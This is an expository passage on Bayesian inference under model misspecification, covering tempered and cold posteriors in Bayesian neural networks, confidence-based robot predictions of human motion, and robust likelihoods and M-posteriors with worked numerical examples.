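The effective sample size cannot exceed α, so the interval has a minimum width. With 50 bins and a model that assumes a standard deviation of 1, this limit is about 1,900 observations when the true standard deviation is 1.1, 140 when it is 1.3 and 24 when it is 1.5. When it is 1.3, the half-width of a 68% interval is always at least about 0.084.

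In this example the floor is unnecessary, because the estimate of the mean is unbiased. With 10,000 observations, a half-width of 0.013 would give correct coverage, so the interval is more than six times as wide as necessary. Nachman and Thaler accept this, arguing that a confidence interval should not be more precise than the model justifies and that coverage means little when the model is wrong.

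The floor is more useful in their particle-collision example, where the estimate is biased. They measured misfit with a classifier two-sample test between real and simulated events, and estimated the test's normal range by running it on 20 random splits of simulated data. As the number of events grew from 500 to 25,000, γ rose from about 3 to 52, while the effective sample size rose only from about 180 to 480.

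The floor also depends on the test. In the normal example, doubling the number of bins to 100 would lower it from 0.084 to roughly 0.06 with the same model and data. A test that misses the relevant kind of misfit would leave the interval too narrow.

### Robots that doubt their model of a person

A robot that moves near people needs to predict where they will go, and its model of them is always incomplete. In 2018, Fisac and colleagues published *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, which lets the robot judge its model from the person's behaviour. The model gives each possible action u a value Q(u), for example by how directly it leads to the person's presumed goal, and assumes

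p(u | β) = exp(βQ(u)) / Σ exp(βQ(u′))

where the sum runs over all available actions u′. A high β means that the person nearly always takes the best action, and at β = 0 all actions are equally likely. The robot keeps a probability distribution over β and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action.

Suppose a person can step toward the goal, sideways or back, with values 0, −1 and −2, and the robot considers β = 5 and β = 0.1 equally likely. It predicts a step toward the goal with probability 68%. The person then steps sideways, perhaps around an obstacle that the robot has not detected. A sideways step has probability 0.7% under β = 5 and 33% under β = 0.1, so the odds become about 50 to 1 in favor of β = 0.1. The predicted probability of a step toward the goal falls to 38%, and the robot plans for a wider range of movements. If the person goes back to walking straight, the odds shift back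 toward β = 5 and the predictions narrow.

The parameter β resembles w but differs from it in two ways. First, the denominator makes p(u | β) a proper probability distribution for every β, so the robot can learn β from the same actions it is modelling. A power likelihood is generally not normalised, so w cannot be learned from the data in this way. Second, β changes the spread of the next action, whereas a power posterior leaves the model's noise in new observations unchanged. Learning β corresponds to estimating the noise variance in the normal example.

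*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu et al., 2020) later applied the idea to robots that infer a person's objective from demonstrations and physical corrections. If none of the objectives that the robot considers explains a correction well, the estimated β is low and the robot learns little from the correction. A low β acts like a low w because it flattens the likelihood over objectives. The method still depends on the form of the model, so it treats a person who reliably pursues a goal outside the robot's list as someone acting at random.

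## Why Bayesian neural networks often predict better with a sharpened posterior

Bayesian neural networks often predict better when the analyst makes the posterior narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect and still disagree about its cause. The usual advice for a wrong likelihood is the opposite, to widen the posterior by lowering the exponent w below one, and the likelihoods of these networks are at least as doubtful as those the advice is meant for.

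### Sharpening everything or only the likelihood

A cold posterior raises the product of prior and likelihood to a power above one. Papers write the power as 1/T, where T is the temperature:

p_T(θ | y) ∝ [p(θ) × p(y | θ)]^(1/T)

Ordinary Bayesian inference uses T = 1, and a posterior with T above one is called "warm". Tempering with w = 1/T sharpens only the likelihood, not the prior.

In the normal example, four observations averaging 1.5 gave a posterior with mean 1.2 and variance 0.2. At T = 0.1, the cold posterior keeps the mean of 1.2 and has variance 0.02. Tempering only the likelihood, with w = 10, gives nearly the same variance, 0.024, but moves the mean to 1.46 because the data get ten times the weight. The cold posterior shrinks to the MAP setting as T approaches zero, while the tempered one shrinks to the maximum-likelihood estimate as w grows.

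With a normal prior, a cold posterior at temperature T is the same as a tempered posterior whose prior variance is multiplied by T. Experimenters use both versions, and the choice sometimes changes the result.

### The 2020 experiments

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) made the effect widely known in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They sampled the weights of a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 images and found that accuracy and log loss improved once T fell below 0.1. At T = 10⁻⁴, which amounts to counting every image 10,000 times, the averaged networks still beat both the ordinary posterior and a single network trained in the ordinary way. For a second network, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures lay between about 0.01 and 0.2.

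Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier papers had already used cold posteriors, in one case because of a coding mistake. The team knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

They then checked the sampler, the prior and the likelihood for faults. To test the sampler, they generated data from the prior of a small network, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. Both their sampler and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is slower but more exact, did best at T = 1, which suggests that the sampler was not the cause. They suspected the prior but could not fix it.

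### Labels cleaner than the likelihood expects

A classifier's likelihood has no setting for label noise, unlike a regression, where the analyst can choose the noise variance. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, work out how much noise the standard likelihood allows. Suppose there are C classes and every set of class probabilities for a training image is equally plausible beforehand. After one label, the expected probability of the labelled class is

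2/(C + 1)

With 100 classes this is about 2%, even if the label is certainly right. Tempering with w = 1/T acts like seeing the label 1/T times, and the expected probability becomes

(1 + 1/T)/(C + 1/T)

At T = 0.01 and 100 classes, this confidence is 50.5%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a real network's confidence may be higher or lower, because its probabilities cannot be set separately for each image.

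Benchmark labels are unusually clean, partly because of how people collect them. Kapoor and colleagues cite Aitchison's argument about datasets that keep an image only if several labellers agree on its class. If a labeller chooses a class with probability p, three independent labellers all choose it with probability p³. The correct likelihood for the surviving images is therefore raised to a power above one. For an image on which one parameter value gives p = 0.9 and another gives 0.6, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first rises from 1.5 to about 3.4.

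As an alternative to tempering, Kapoor and colleagues propose the noisy Dirichlet model. It keeps the standard likelihood and multiplies the prior, at each training image, by

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_C)^(α − 1)

where p₁ to p_C are the network's class probabilities. With α below one, this factor favours networks that are confident in some class, without specifying which. With two classes and α = 2, it becomes the factor that Slavutsky and Blei use to encourage doubt. The expected probability of the observed label becomes (α + 1)/(Cα + 1), so α = 0.01 with 100 classes again gives 50.5%.

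In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the standard likelihood did best at T = 10⁻³. The noisy Dirichlet model, with α = 10⁻⁶ and a normal approximation for numerical stability, did about equally well at every temperature, including T = 1. The best T and the best α both changed with the amount of label noise. This supports the view that cooling corrects an assumption about noise, at least for this sampler and these images.

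### Data augmentation

Training programs often alter images at random, for example by flipping or cropping them, and keep the label. If there are K possible alterations t₁ to t_K, Kapoor and colleagues show that the usual sampler then targets

p(θ) × ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), θ)^(1/K)

Each step uses one of an image's K altered versions, so on average each version gets 1/K of the weight. The sampler therefore tempers the likelihood of the enlarged dataset with w = 1/K, and cooling the likelihood to T = 1/K restores each version's full weight.

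Whether the altered images should get full weight depends on how much new information they contain. If every alteration returned the original image, T = 1/K would count the same evidence K times. As expected, the best temperature in the experiments fell as the alterations became more varied, from T = 1 for simple flips (K = 2) to between 0.01 and 0.1 for crops (K of about 100) and 10⁻⁴ or less for a much more varied set.

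Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without data augmentation, and the benefit of sharpening disappeared. They also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised chips, using as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through CIFAR-10. At T = 1 and without augmentation, it reached 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 88.5% for a deep ensemble and 83.4% for a single ordinary network. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of all the temperatures they tried.

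This is strong evidence that augmentation causes much of the effect on CIFAR-10, but it does not explain the effect that Wenzel and colleagues found on the film reviews without augmentation. The two groups used different samplers and different priors, with a variance of 1 in the first study and 1/40 in the second, so the disagreement could come from either.

Data augmentation is often enough to make a sharpened posterior predict better, but it is not necessary, since Noci and colleagues produced the effect without augmentation by shrinking the training set. Nabarro and colleagues found that the effect persisted when they used a valid likelihood for augmented data, one that averages the network's predictions over the altered versions of an image. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data badly, since no labeller considers every altered version before choosing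 a label.

### Poorly chosen priors

Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their normal prior with variance 1. A typical network gave high probability to the same few classes for almost every image, which is implausible for photographs. But a sharpened posterior still predicted better when they changed the prior's variance.

Izmailov and colleagues found that the shape of the prior mattered little when they used a more exact sampler. On the film reviews, accuracy was 86.6% with a normal prior, 86.3% with a mixture of normals and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. Fortuin and colleagues had found that heavy-tailed priors weakened the benefit of sharpening in fully connected networks, but Kapoor and colleagues reported that such priors did not remove it in convolutional networks trained with data augmentation.

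A sufficiently bad prior can produce the effect. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, gave a small convolutional network for handwritten digits a prior with a standard deviation of 0.0005. The network fitted even the training data badly, and raising the likelihood to a higher power helped a great deal. With a standard deviation of 1, the gain was much smaller. This resembles the prior-data conflict in the normal example.

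### Underfitting and the opposite, warm effect

Zhang argues that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only if it makes the posterior underfit. The argument concerns tempering of the likelihood alone. Let G(w) be the training loss, −log p(y | θ), averaged over the power posterior. Then

dG/dw = −Var_w[log p(y | θ)]

where Var_w is the variance over the power posterior. A small increase in w multiplies the density of each θ by a small power of its likelihood, which shifts probability toward values that fit the training data better. The training loss therefore never rises with w. If the test loss also falls as w rises above one, some other posterior is better on both training and test data, which is Zhang's definition of underfitting.

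The theorem follows almost directly from that definition, so it does not identify a cause, but it helps explain why statisticians and neural-network researchers recommend opposite powers. In linear regressions with exact inference, Zhang found that a power above one helped when the model assumed too much noise, and a power below one helped when it assumed too little. Zhang calls the second case the warm posterior effect.

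Similarly, the unit-variance model's interval for the mean needs w = 1/4 to have the right width if the true standard deviation is 2, but w = 4 if it is 0.5. Statisticians who study misspecification usually worry about the first case, where the data vary more than the model assumes, but classifiers trained on clean image labels fall in the second. The exponent can also matter more for a neural network's predictions than for a small model's, since McLatchie and colleagues' theorem does not cover such networks.

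Zhang also tested augmentation on the digits. Ordinary augmentation made cooling more useful, but when the augmentation scrambled the pixels with a fixed permutation, raising w increased the average test loss of the individual networks. Softening the likelihood is thus not enough to make cooling worthwhile; the altered images must also be informative about the real task.

Zhang further shows that a tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood. For a two-class problem, the new likelihood replaces a probability p with

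p^w / (p^w + (1 − p)^w)

so with w = 4, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.97. The new prior gains a factor p^w + (1 − p)^w at each training input, which is 0.96 for p = 0.99 and 0.125 for p = 0.5. This justifies the distribution over the weights, but not quite the usual predictions. Analysts normally average the original probabilities, such as 0.7, over that distribution, whereas Bayes' rule in the new model would average the sharpened ones.

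Sharpening the whole posterior and sharpening only the likelihood need separate treatment because they gave different results for network size. Wenzel and colleagues cooled both the likelihood and the prior and found that larger networks needed lower temperatures. Zhang tempered only the likelihood and found a weaker effect in larger networks.

### Errors from approximating the posterior

The explanations so far would apply even if the posterior were computed exactly. Most practical methods only approximate it, which adds further error, and one common method can make predictions too uncertain on inputs similar to the training data.

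In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) study linear regression with a correct likelihood and prior. They compare the exact posterior with the mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent. The approximation has the same mean as the exact posterior, and its variance for each weight is one divided by the matching diagonal entry of the exact precision matrix.

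Take two weights with prior variance 1, noise variance 1 and two inputs that are always equal in training, with squares that sum to 10 for each input. The exact precision matrix has 11 on the diagonal and 10 off it, so the mean-field variance of each weight is 1/11. Now compare the variance of the predicted mean at test inputs of length one:

| Weights | Test input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Temperature that corrects it |
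|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Along the training direction | 0.048 | 0.091 | 0.52 |
| 2 | At right angles to it | 1 | 0.091 | 11 |
| 1,024 | Along the training direction | 0.048 | 0.98 | 0.049 |
| 1,024 | At right angles to it | 1 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

In the rows for 1,024 weights, the total squared size of the inputs is unchanged. The data determine one combination of weights precisely, but the mean-field approximation must spread that information over 1,024 variances, so each stays close to its prior value of 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that for any training set in this kind of model, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is at least as large as the exact one, so cooling can help even when the model is correct.

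They prefer to cool the prior and likelihood together here, because this scales the variance and leaves the already correct mean unchanged. On real regression datasets with 500 fixed nonlinear features, the temperature that best matched the exact predictions was below 1 for familiar inputs. It was always higher for shifted inputs, and often above 1. Their evidence for neural networks is more limited. In one small example, a network with 512 units per layer gave much wider intervals than one with 16.

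Approximation cannot be the whole explanation, since Zhang found the effect in regressions with exact posteriors.

### Comparing priors and inference methods directly

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, varied the prior and the inference method in the same experiment. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The priors were normal, Laplace, and the especially heavy-tailed Cauchy and Student-t. For each combination of a prior and one of seven inference methods, they cooled the prior and likelihood together from T = 1 down to 10⁻⁷, repeating each run with three random seeds. They left out data augmentation so that it could not explain the results.

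The accuracy curves for the four priors nearly overlapped within each method and dataset. The methods differed much more:

| Inference method | How it represents the posterior | Response to cooling | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop and IVON | An independent normal distribution for each weight | Strong | Weakest overall, even at the best temperatures |
| Linearised Laplace | A normal distribution around the MAP weights | Varied | Good log loss, poor calibration |
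| Two particle methods (SVGD and WGD) | Several networks, pushed apart in their weights | Weak | Often as good as ordinary training or better |
| Function-space versions of both | Several networks, pushed apart in their predictions | Slight, but clearer than in weight space | Often as good as ordinary training or better |

The row for the Laplace method is the least certain, because Cheng and colleagues describe its response as pronounced in their results but mixed in their conclusion.

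Every method used the same data, likelihood and augmentation policy, so the differences between them must come largely from the approximation and its tuning. Clean labels alone would not explain why independent normal distributions needed much more cooling than sets of networks. The strong response of the two mean-field methods to temperature also fits Odgers and colleagues' theory. The weak response of the particle methods is harder to interpret, because a handful of networks may be too few to show how wide the posterior is. If so, these methods could be insensitive to temperature without being accurate.

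The finding about priors is also narrow, because Cheng and colleagues fixed the scale of each prior, tried only simple families and used a small tuning budget. They chose the training settings by validation accuracy, which may favour correct answers over good probabilities. Priors designed for a particular network could matter more, and Fortuin and colleagues saw larger effects of the prior with a sampler than with variational methods.

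### Using a tuned temperature

Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to choose the inference method first, then tune the temperature on validation data, and only then work on simple prior families. This is reasonable if the aim is good predictions on similar data. For good probabilities, the validation score should be log loss or another measure that penalises false confidence, because accuracy does not.

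The best temperature alone does not show which fault it corrects. A value of 0.05 could result from clean labels, data augmentation, an overly narrow prior or a mean-field approximation. To find the cause, an analyst has to change one ingredient at a time and tune the temperature again. If the best temperature returns to 1 when augmentation is turned off, augmentation is the likely cause, and if it returns to 1 with a different inference method, the likely cause is the approximation. Using a likelihood or prior that allows for clean labels, such as the noisy Dirichlet model, similarly tests whether the original model assumed too much label noise.

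A temperature tuned on familiar inputs can also make the uncertainty worse after a shift. In the example with two weights, tuning on validation data along the training direction would give T = 0.52. At right angles to that direction, this cooling would reduce the variance from 0.091 to 0.048, further below the exact value of 1. Cooling can also help after a shift; in the covariate-shift experiments, it improved accuracy on noisy images. Choosing a temperature for shifted inputs therefore requires validation data with a similar shift.

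## Robust likelihoods and losses that limit the pull of odd data

Tempering gives every observation the same reduced weight, even when only one of them is odd. Suppose nine readings are 0, a tenth is 20, the model assumes normal noise with variance 1, and the prior on the mean θ is flat. The posterior has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.32, so its 95% interval, 1.38 to 2.62, contains none of the ten readings. Tempering widens this interval but leaves it centred on 2. The interval reaches 0 only when the tempering weight w falls below about 0.1, so that the ten readings together count as about one. A robust likelihood reduces the weight of the reading at 20 and leaves the weights of the other nine almost unchanged.

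### How far one observation can move the posterior

The influence of an observation is the change it makes to the posterior. In the normal model with ten readings, moving one reading by a unit moves the posterior mean by 0.1, however far out that reading is. A reading at 200 instead of 20 would move the mean to 20 and leave the standard deviation at 0.32. This happens because the score, the slope of the log-likelihood, is y − θ for a normal reading y, which grows without limit as y moves away from θ.

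Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, extend this idea from the mean to the whole posterior. Let ρ(y, θ) be the loss for one observation, which in ordinary Bayesian inference is the negative log-likelihood, and let L(θ) be its average over the n observations. They mix a small share ε of an extra point y₀ into the data and differentiate the posterior density at ε = 0. The result is

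influence of y₀ at θ = n × p(θ | y) × (D(θ) − posterior average of D)

where D(θ) = L(θ) − ρ(y₀, θ). With the normal loss (y₀ − θ)²/2, the part that depends on y₀ is n × p(θ | y) × y₀ × (θ − posterior mean), so one bad reading can change the density by any amount. Ghosh and Basu (2016), in *Robust Bayes estimation using the density power divergence*, had derived an influence function of this type for one particular robust loss. *On Robust Pseudo-Bayes Estimation for the Independent Non-homogeneous Set-up* (2019) extends their measure to observations that do not share a distribution.

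### Four ways to limit the influence

Write r = y − θ for the distance of a reading from the mean. Student-t errors replace the normal density with one proportional to

(1 + r²/γ)^(−(γ+1)/2)

where γ is the number of degrees of freedom. Small values of γ give heavy tails, and the distribution approaches the normal as γ grows. The score is (γ + 1)r/(γ + r²). With γ = 4 it rises to 1.25 at r = 2 and then declines, so the reading at 20 has a smaller effect than a reading at 1.

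A contamination mixture states outright that some readings are bad. For example, each reading could have the density

0.95 × Normal(θ, 1) + 0.05 × Normal(θ, 100)

where the second number in each bracket is the variance. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular reading came from the wide component. This is 4% for a reading 2 units from the mean, 31% at 3 units and 94% at 4 units. At 20 units it is practically 100%, and the reading's pull falls to a hundredth of its normal value.

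The Huber loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, changes the squared error only beyond a threshold c:

ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ c, and c|r| − c²/2 otherwise

The score equals r when |r| ≤ c and stays at c or −c beyond that. The posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−Σρ(rᵢ)).

The density power divergence, also called the beta-divergence, uses the model's own density to decide how much each point counts. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, the loss is

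−(1/(β − 1)) × Σ p(yᵢ | θ)^(β−1) + (n/β) × ∫ p(y | θ)^β dy

As β approaches 1, this becomes the negative log-likelihood, apart from a constant. Differentiating the sum gives each observation's ordinary score multiplied by p(yᵢ | θ)^(β−1), so a point with very low density under the model gets almost no weight. The integral ensures that the true parameter still minimises the expected loss if the model is correct. For a normal model with known variance, the integral does not depend on θ.

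The table applies the four methods to the ten readings, with γ = 4, c = 1 and β = 1.2. Pull is the absolute value of the score. The last column shows how much larger the estimate's sampling variance would be than the ordinary mean's if every reading were normal with variance 1.

| Method | Pull at distance 1 | Pull at distance 3 | Pull at distance 20 | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Extra variance with normal data |
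|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 3 | 20 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 0% |
| Student-t | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 8% |
| Mixture | 0.99 | 2.07 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 1% |
| Huber | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 11% |
| Beta-divergence | 0.75 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 4% |

All four methods recover a mean near 0 from the nine agreeing readings, but they do modestly worse than the normal likelihood when the normal model is right. The beta-divergence row uses a very wide normal prior because a flat one would not give a proper posterior. The loss levels off as θ moves away from the data, so the product of a flat prior and exp(−loss) has infinite total mass.

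The tuning values control how much precision the analyst gives up for protection against odd data, as *Robust Empirical Bayes Small Area Estimation with Density Power Divergence* (2017) notes for the beta-divergence. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.5 increases the extra variance from 4% to 19%. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that the integral in the loss has a closed form for exponential families, which include the normal and Poisson distributions, but that a good β is hard to choose. Lee and colleagues learn both β and the tempering exponent from held-out data.

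These methods also help in the earlier example where tempering could not, in which a faulty instrument produced 5% of the readings, centred on 10. The true mean was 0, but the normal model's best-fitting mean was 0.5. The Huber loss moves the best-fitting mean to about 0.08, Student-t errors to 0.03 and the beta-divergence to 0.0001. Each method leaves a small bias, so the interval would still eventually exclude 0, but only after many more readings than under the normal model.

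### Where Student-t tails are too light

Student-t errors are the most common robust choice in Bayesian regression. *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression* (Gagnon and Hayashi, 2022) examines how the posterior changes as outliers move infinitely far from the rest of the data. If the noise scale σ is unknown, the outliers' influence on the posterior never disappears completely.

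The density of an outcome y far from the regression line is approximately proportional to

(1/σ) × (|y|/σ)^(−(γ+1)) = σ^γ × |y|^(−(γ+1))

This expression no longer contains the regression coefficients, so the outlier no longer tilts the line. But it still contains the factor σ^γ, which grows with σ. With γ = 4, doubling σ makes the outlier 16 times as probable. The posterior therefore shifts toward larger σ, which widens the intervals for every coefficient.

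Gagnon and Hayashi measured the effect on 20 simulated points along a line with slope 1, with the last outcome moved out to infinity:

| Degrees of freedom | Standard deviation of the slope, outlier included | Standard deviation, outlier deleted | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.038 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.040 | 80% |

The degrees of freedom γ also limit the share of outliers the theorem covers. In large samples the limit is about 1/(γ + 1), which is 20% for γ = 4 and 9% for γ = 10. Low values of γ reduce precision when the errors are normal. At γ = 4 the variance of the estimated coefficients is about 10% higher than that of least squares, a slightly larger increase than in the table of ten readings because σ is also unknown here. Gagnon and Hayashi conclude that values around 4 are generally suitable.

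Removing an outlier's influence on the posterior entirely requires heavier tails than any Student-t distribution has. *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science* (2023) attributes this finding to Desgagné's work on models with an unknown location and scale. Desgagné's alternative, the log-Pareto-tailed normal, matches the normal density exactly in the middle and has tails proportional to (1/|z|) × (1/log|z|)^θ, where θ is here a fixed tail constant. As an outlier moves toward infinity, the factors of the scale σ cancel and the outlier's influence on the posterior vanishes.

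### How heavy tails settle a conflict between prior and data

The same mathematics describes an outlier and a prior that contradicts the data, since each is a source of information that conflicts with the others. With a prior centred on 0 and a single observation of 10, the posterior peaks where the two pull equally hard in opposite directions. If both are normal with variance 1, the prior pulls with strength θ and the observation with strength 10 − θ, so the peak is at 5.

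A Student-t prior with γ = 4 exerts a pull of 5θ/(4 + θ²). At θ = 9.5 this is about 0.5, which matches the observation's pull of 10 − 9.5, so the posterior peaks near 9.5. The table shows the other combinations.

| Prior | Noise | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5.00 | 0.71 |
| Student-t | Normal | 9.49 | 1.03 |
| Normal | Student-t | 0.51 | 1.03 |
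| Student-t | Student-t | 5.00 | 4.29 |

When the prior and the data conflict, the posterior discounts the source with the heavier tails. If the tails are equally heavy, it discounts neither and has two peaks, at 0.42 and 9.58. The density at 5, where the normal model put its single peak, is 16% of the density at either peak. The 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to 11.2 and covers both peaks, so the posterior reflects the analyst's doubt about which source to trust.

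Gelman, in *It's not "prior-data conflict"*, suggests these replacements, provided the analyst is open about having changed the model. This openness matters because an analyst who gives the prior heavy tails has decided in advance to believe the data if the two disagree, while one who gives the noise heavy tails has decided to believe the prior. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, uses a heavy-tailed prior and acknowledges the strong assumption that the model of the data is right and the data are trustworthy.

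O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review formal proofs that a posterior eventually disregards one of the conflicting sources, for models that range from one observation of one parameter to many location parameters. They warn that these results fall far short of covering the complicated models that analysts routinely use. Gagnon's theorems for linear regression fill part of this gap.

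#### Mixture priors

Mixing a narrow and a wide normal distribution also gives a prior heavier tails and keeps the calculation simple. With the prior 0.9 × Normal(0, 1) + 0.1 × Normal(0, 100) and one observation with noise variance 1, each component gives its own normal posterior, and the observation shifts weight toward the component that predicted it better.

| Observation | Posterior weight of the wide component | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
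|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 44% | 2.86 | 1.29 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 9.90 | 0.99 |

With an observation at 1, the posterior is almost the same as under the narrow prior alone, which gives a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71. At 4, it is unclear whether the narrow prior was wrong, and the posterior is widest. At 10, the narrow component has almost no posterior weight.

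#### Priors that are too narrow

Heavy tails resolve a conflict less reliably when the prior is overconfident. Suppose the prior is centred at 0 with scale 0.01, and the observation is 5. With a Student-t prior (γ = 4), more than 99.9% of the posterior probability stays near 0, because the observation is 500 prior scales away and a density that falls like |z|⁻⁵ is almost zero there. With the log-Pareto-tailed normal, about a third of the probability stays near 0 and the rest is around 5.

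Gagnon therefore proposes a prior whose density follows the normal in the middle and is constant beyond a chosen point. In this example, the posterior centres on 5 with a standard deviation of 1, as it would with a flat prior. In a regression with unknown σ, a factor of 1/σ remains for each conflicting prior, but this factor does not grow as the prior gets closer to a normal one. However, a density with constant tails has infinite total mass, so the analyst cannot use this prior when there are more parameters than observations.

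### What the theory of M-posteriors guarantees

Marusic and colleagues study all posteriors of the form

prior × exp(−Σ ρ(yᵢ, θ))

rescaled to a total probability of one. This is generalised Bayes with a loss that is a sum over observations. They call the result an M-posterior, after the M-estimator, which is the value of θ that minimises the same sum.

In large samples, and under mild conditions on the loss and the prior, the M-posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the M-estimator. It therefore concentrates on the true value whenever the M-estimator converges to it, as happens with the Huber loss and symmetric noise. The M-posterior loses precision when the simple model is right, because its centre varies from dataset to dataset exactly as the M-estimator does. This accounts for the 11% in the table for the Huber loss.

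With skewed data, limiting the influence of large values can bias the estimate. Marusic and colleagues show this for exponentially distributed data, where large values are common and legitimate. If the Huber score with c = 1 is applied to θy − 1, the estimated rate converges to about 1.26 when the true rate is 1, because the threshold limits the high values but not the low ones. Subtracting the score's expected value under the model, here −0.135, removes the bias. This correction relies on the model being right for the bulk of the data.

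Their robustness results relate the influence function to the score. If the score is bounded, the loss is convex and grows without limit as θ moves away, and the prior density is bounded, then no single point can have unlimited influence on the posterior density at any θ. Non-convex losses, such as the one from Student-t errors, need a stronger condition on the prior, such as a finite mean and tails that fall fast enough. A convex loss with an unbounded score always gives unlimited influence.

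#### Breakdown

Influence functions describe the effect of a tiny amount of contamination. Marusic and colleagues also define a breakdown point for larger amounts, which is the smallest share of observations that can shift the posterior arbitrarily far if their values are changed freely. For the normal model it is 1/n, a single observation. For a symmetric convex loss with a bounded score and a flat prior it is one half, the highest one can expect, because beyond that point most of the observations are bad.

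A normal prior combined with the Huber loss never breaks down by this definition, because each observation has a bounded pull, at most 1 when c = 1, while the prior's pull grows without limit. If all ten readings were a million and the prior had mean 0 and variance 1, the posterior would have mean 10 and standard deviation 1. That answer is absurd, but it is a finite distance from the original one. Losses that level off, such as the beta-divergence for a normal mean, also never break down with any proper prior that has a finite variance. Marusic and colleagues regard this as a defect, since a catastrophic failure would not show in the posterior, and they recommend robust losses that keep growing.

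#### Two experiments

Marusic and colleagues tested the Huber loss on a clustering problem with 2,000 points from three skewed groups. A mixture of normal distributions with the ordinary likelihood produced five clusters, the same kind of error as in Miller and Dunson's experiment with skewed data. The version with the Huber loss produced the correct three.

The gains were smaller on a set of a million film ratings in which some users' data had been replaced with random values. The score is the negative log-likelihood on held-out data, and lower is better.

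| Share of corrupted users | M-posterior | Standard posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.689 | 1.724 |
| 5% | 1.727 | 1.739 |
| 10% | 1.748 | 1.758 |

They attribute the modest gains to the rating scale, which runs from 1 to 5 and so rules out extreme outliers. The M-posterior's advantage was largest when they added no corruption, which they take as a sign that the original data were already mildly contaminated. But the advantage shrank as they corrupted more users, so these results are weak evidence that the method protects against that kind of corruption.

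### Why the width of a loss-based posterior needs calibrating

A probability density must integrate to one, which fixes the scale of a likelihood, but nothing similar fixes the scale of a loss. As Jewson points out, multiplying a loss by a constant leaves its best-fitting parameter unchanged but changes the posterior's uncertainty. Doubling the Huber loss for the ten readings keeps the mean at 0.11 and reduces the standard deviation from 0.33 to 0.24, and the loss alone doesn't determine which standard deviation is right.

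With the beta-divergence, the posterior depends on the unit of measurement. Converting readings from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100, so with β = 1.2 the loss falls by a factor of 100^0.2, or about 2.5. In large samples, the posterior variance, converted back to metres, is therefore about 2.5 times as large. The ordinary posterior does not change with the unit, because a constant factor in the density cancels in Bayes' rule.

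The remedy is to multiply the loss by w, the same exponent used for a wrong likelihood. For the Huber loss with c = 1 and truly normal data, the average curvature H is 0.683 and the variance J of the score is 0.516. The uncalibrated 95% interval is too wide, covering the true mean 97.6% of the time. The correct exponent is H/J, about 1.32, which narrows the posterior.

*Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) avoids having to choose the exponent w. Its method takes draws from a posterior computed at any convenient w, then shifts and rescales them to match the sandwich covariance. In a regression with the Huber loss and clustered observations, the adjusted posterior's coverage and interval width stayed stable across a wide range of exponents, while the uncorrected posterior varied markedly. Unlike a single exponent, the method can also correct several parameters at once.

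### When the odd data are real

A method that discounts surprising observations can discard the most important ones. Jewson notes that analysts usually treat outliers as a fault in the data, but that they may equally result from a component missing from the model. Suppose the ten readings are insurance claims, nine of them 0 and one 20. The average cost per policy is 2, and an insurer that set its premiums from the robust estimate near 0 would lose money. The insurer needs to estimate the ordinary mean, although the interval around it, 1.38 to 2.62, is still far too narrow.

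One reply is that the ordinary likelihood does not handle the rare event well either. Its predictive distribution puts the next reading at 2 ± 2.06 and gives another reading of 20 almost no chance. The logarithmic score also makes the answer depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tails, since −log p grows without limit as p approaches 0. Jewson stresses that changing the tails slightly or removing one outlier can lead to very different conclusions. A normal likelihood is therefore a strong assumption about extreme data, even when the analyst chose it by default.

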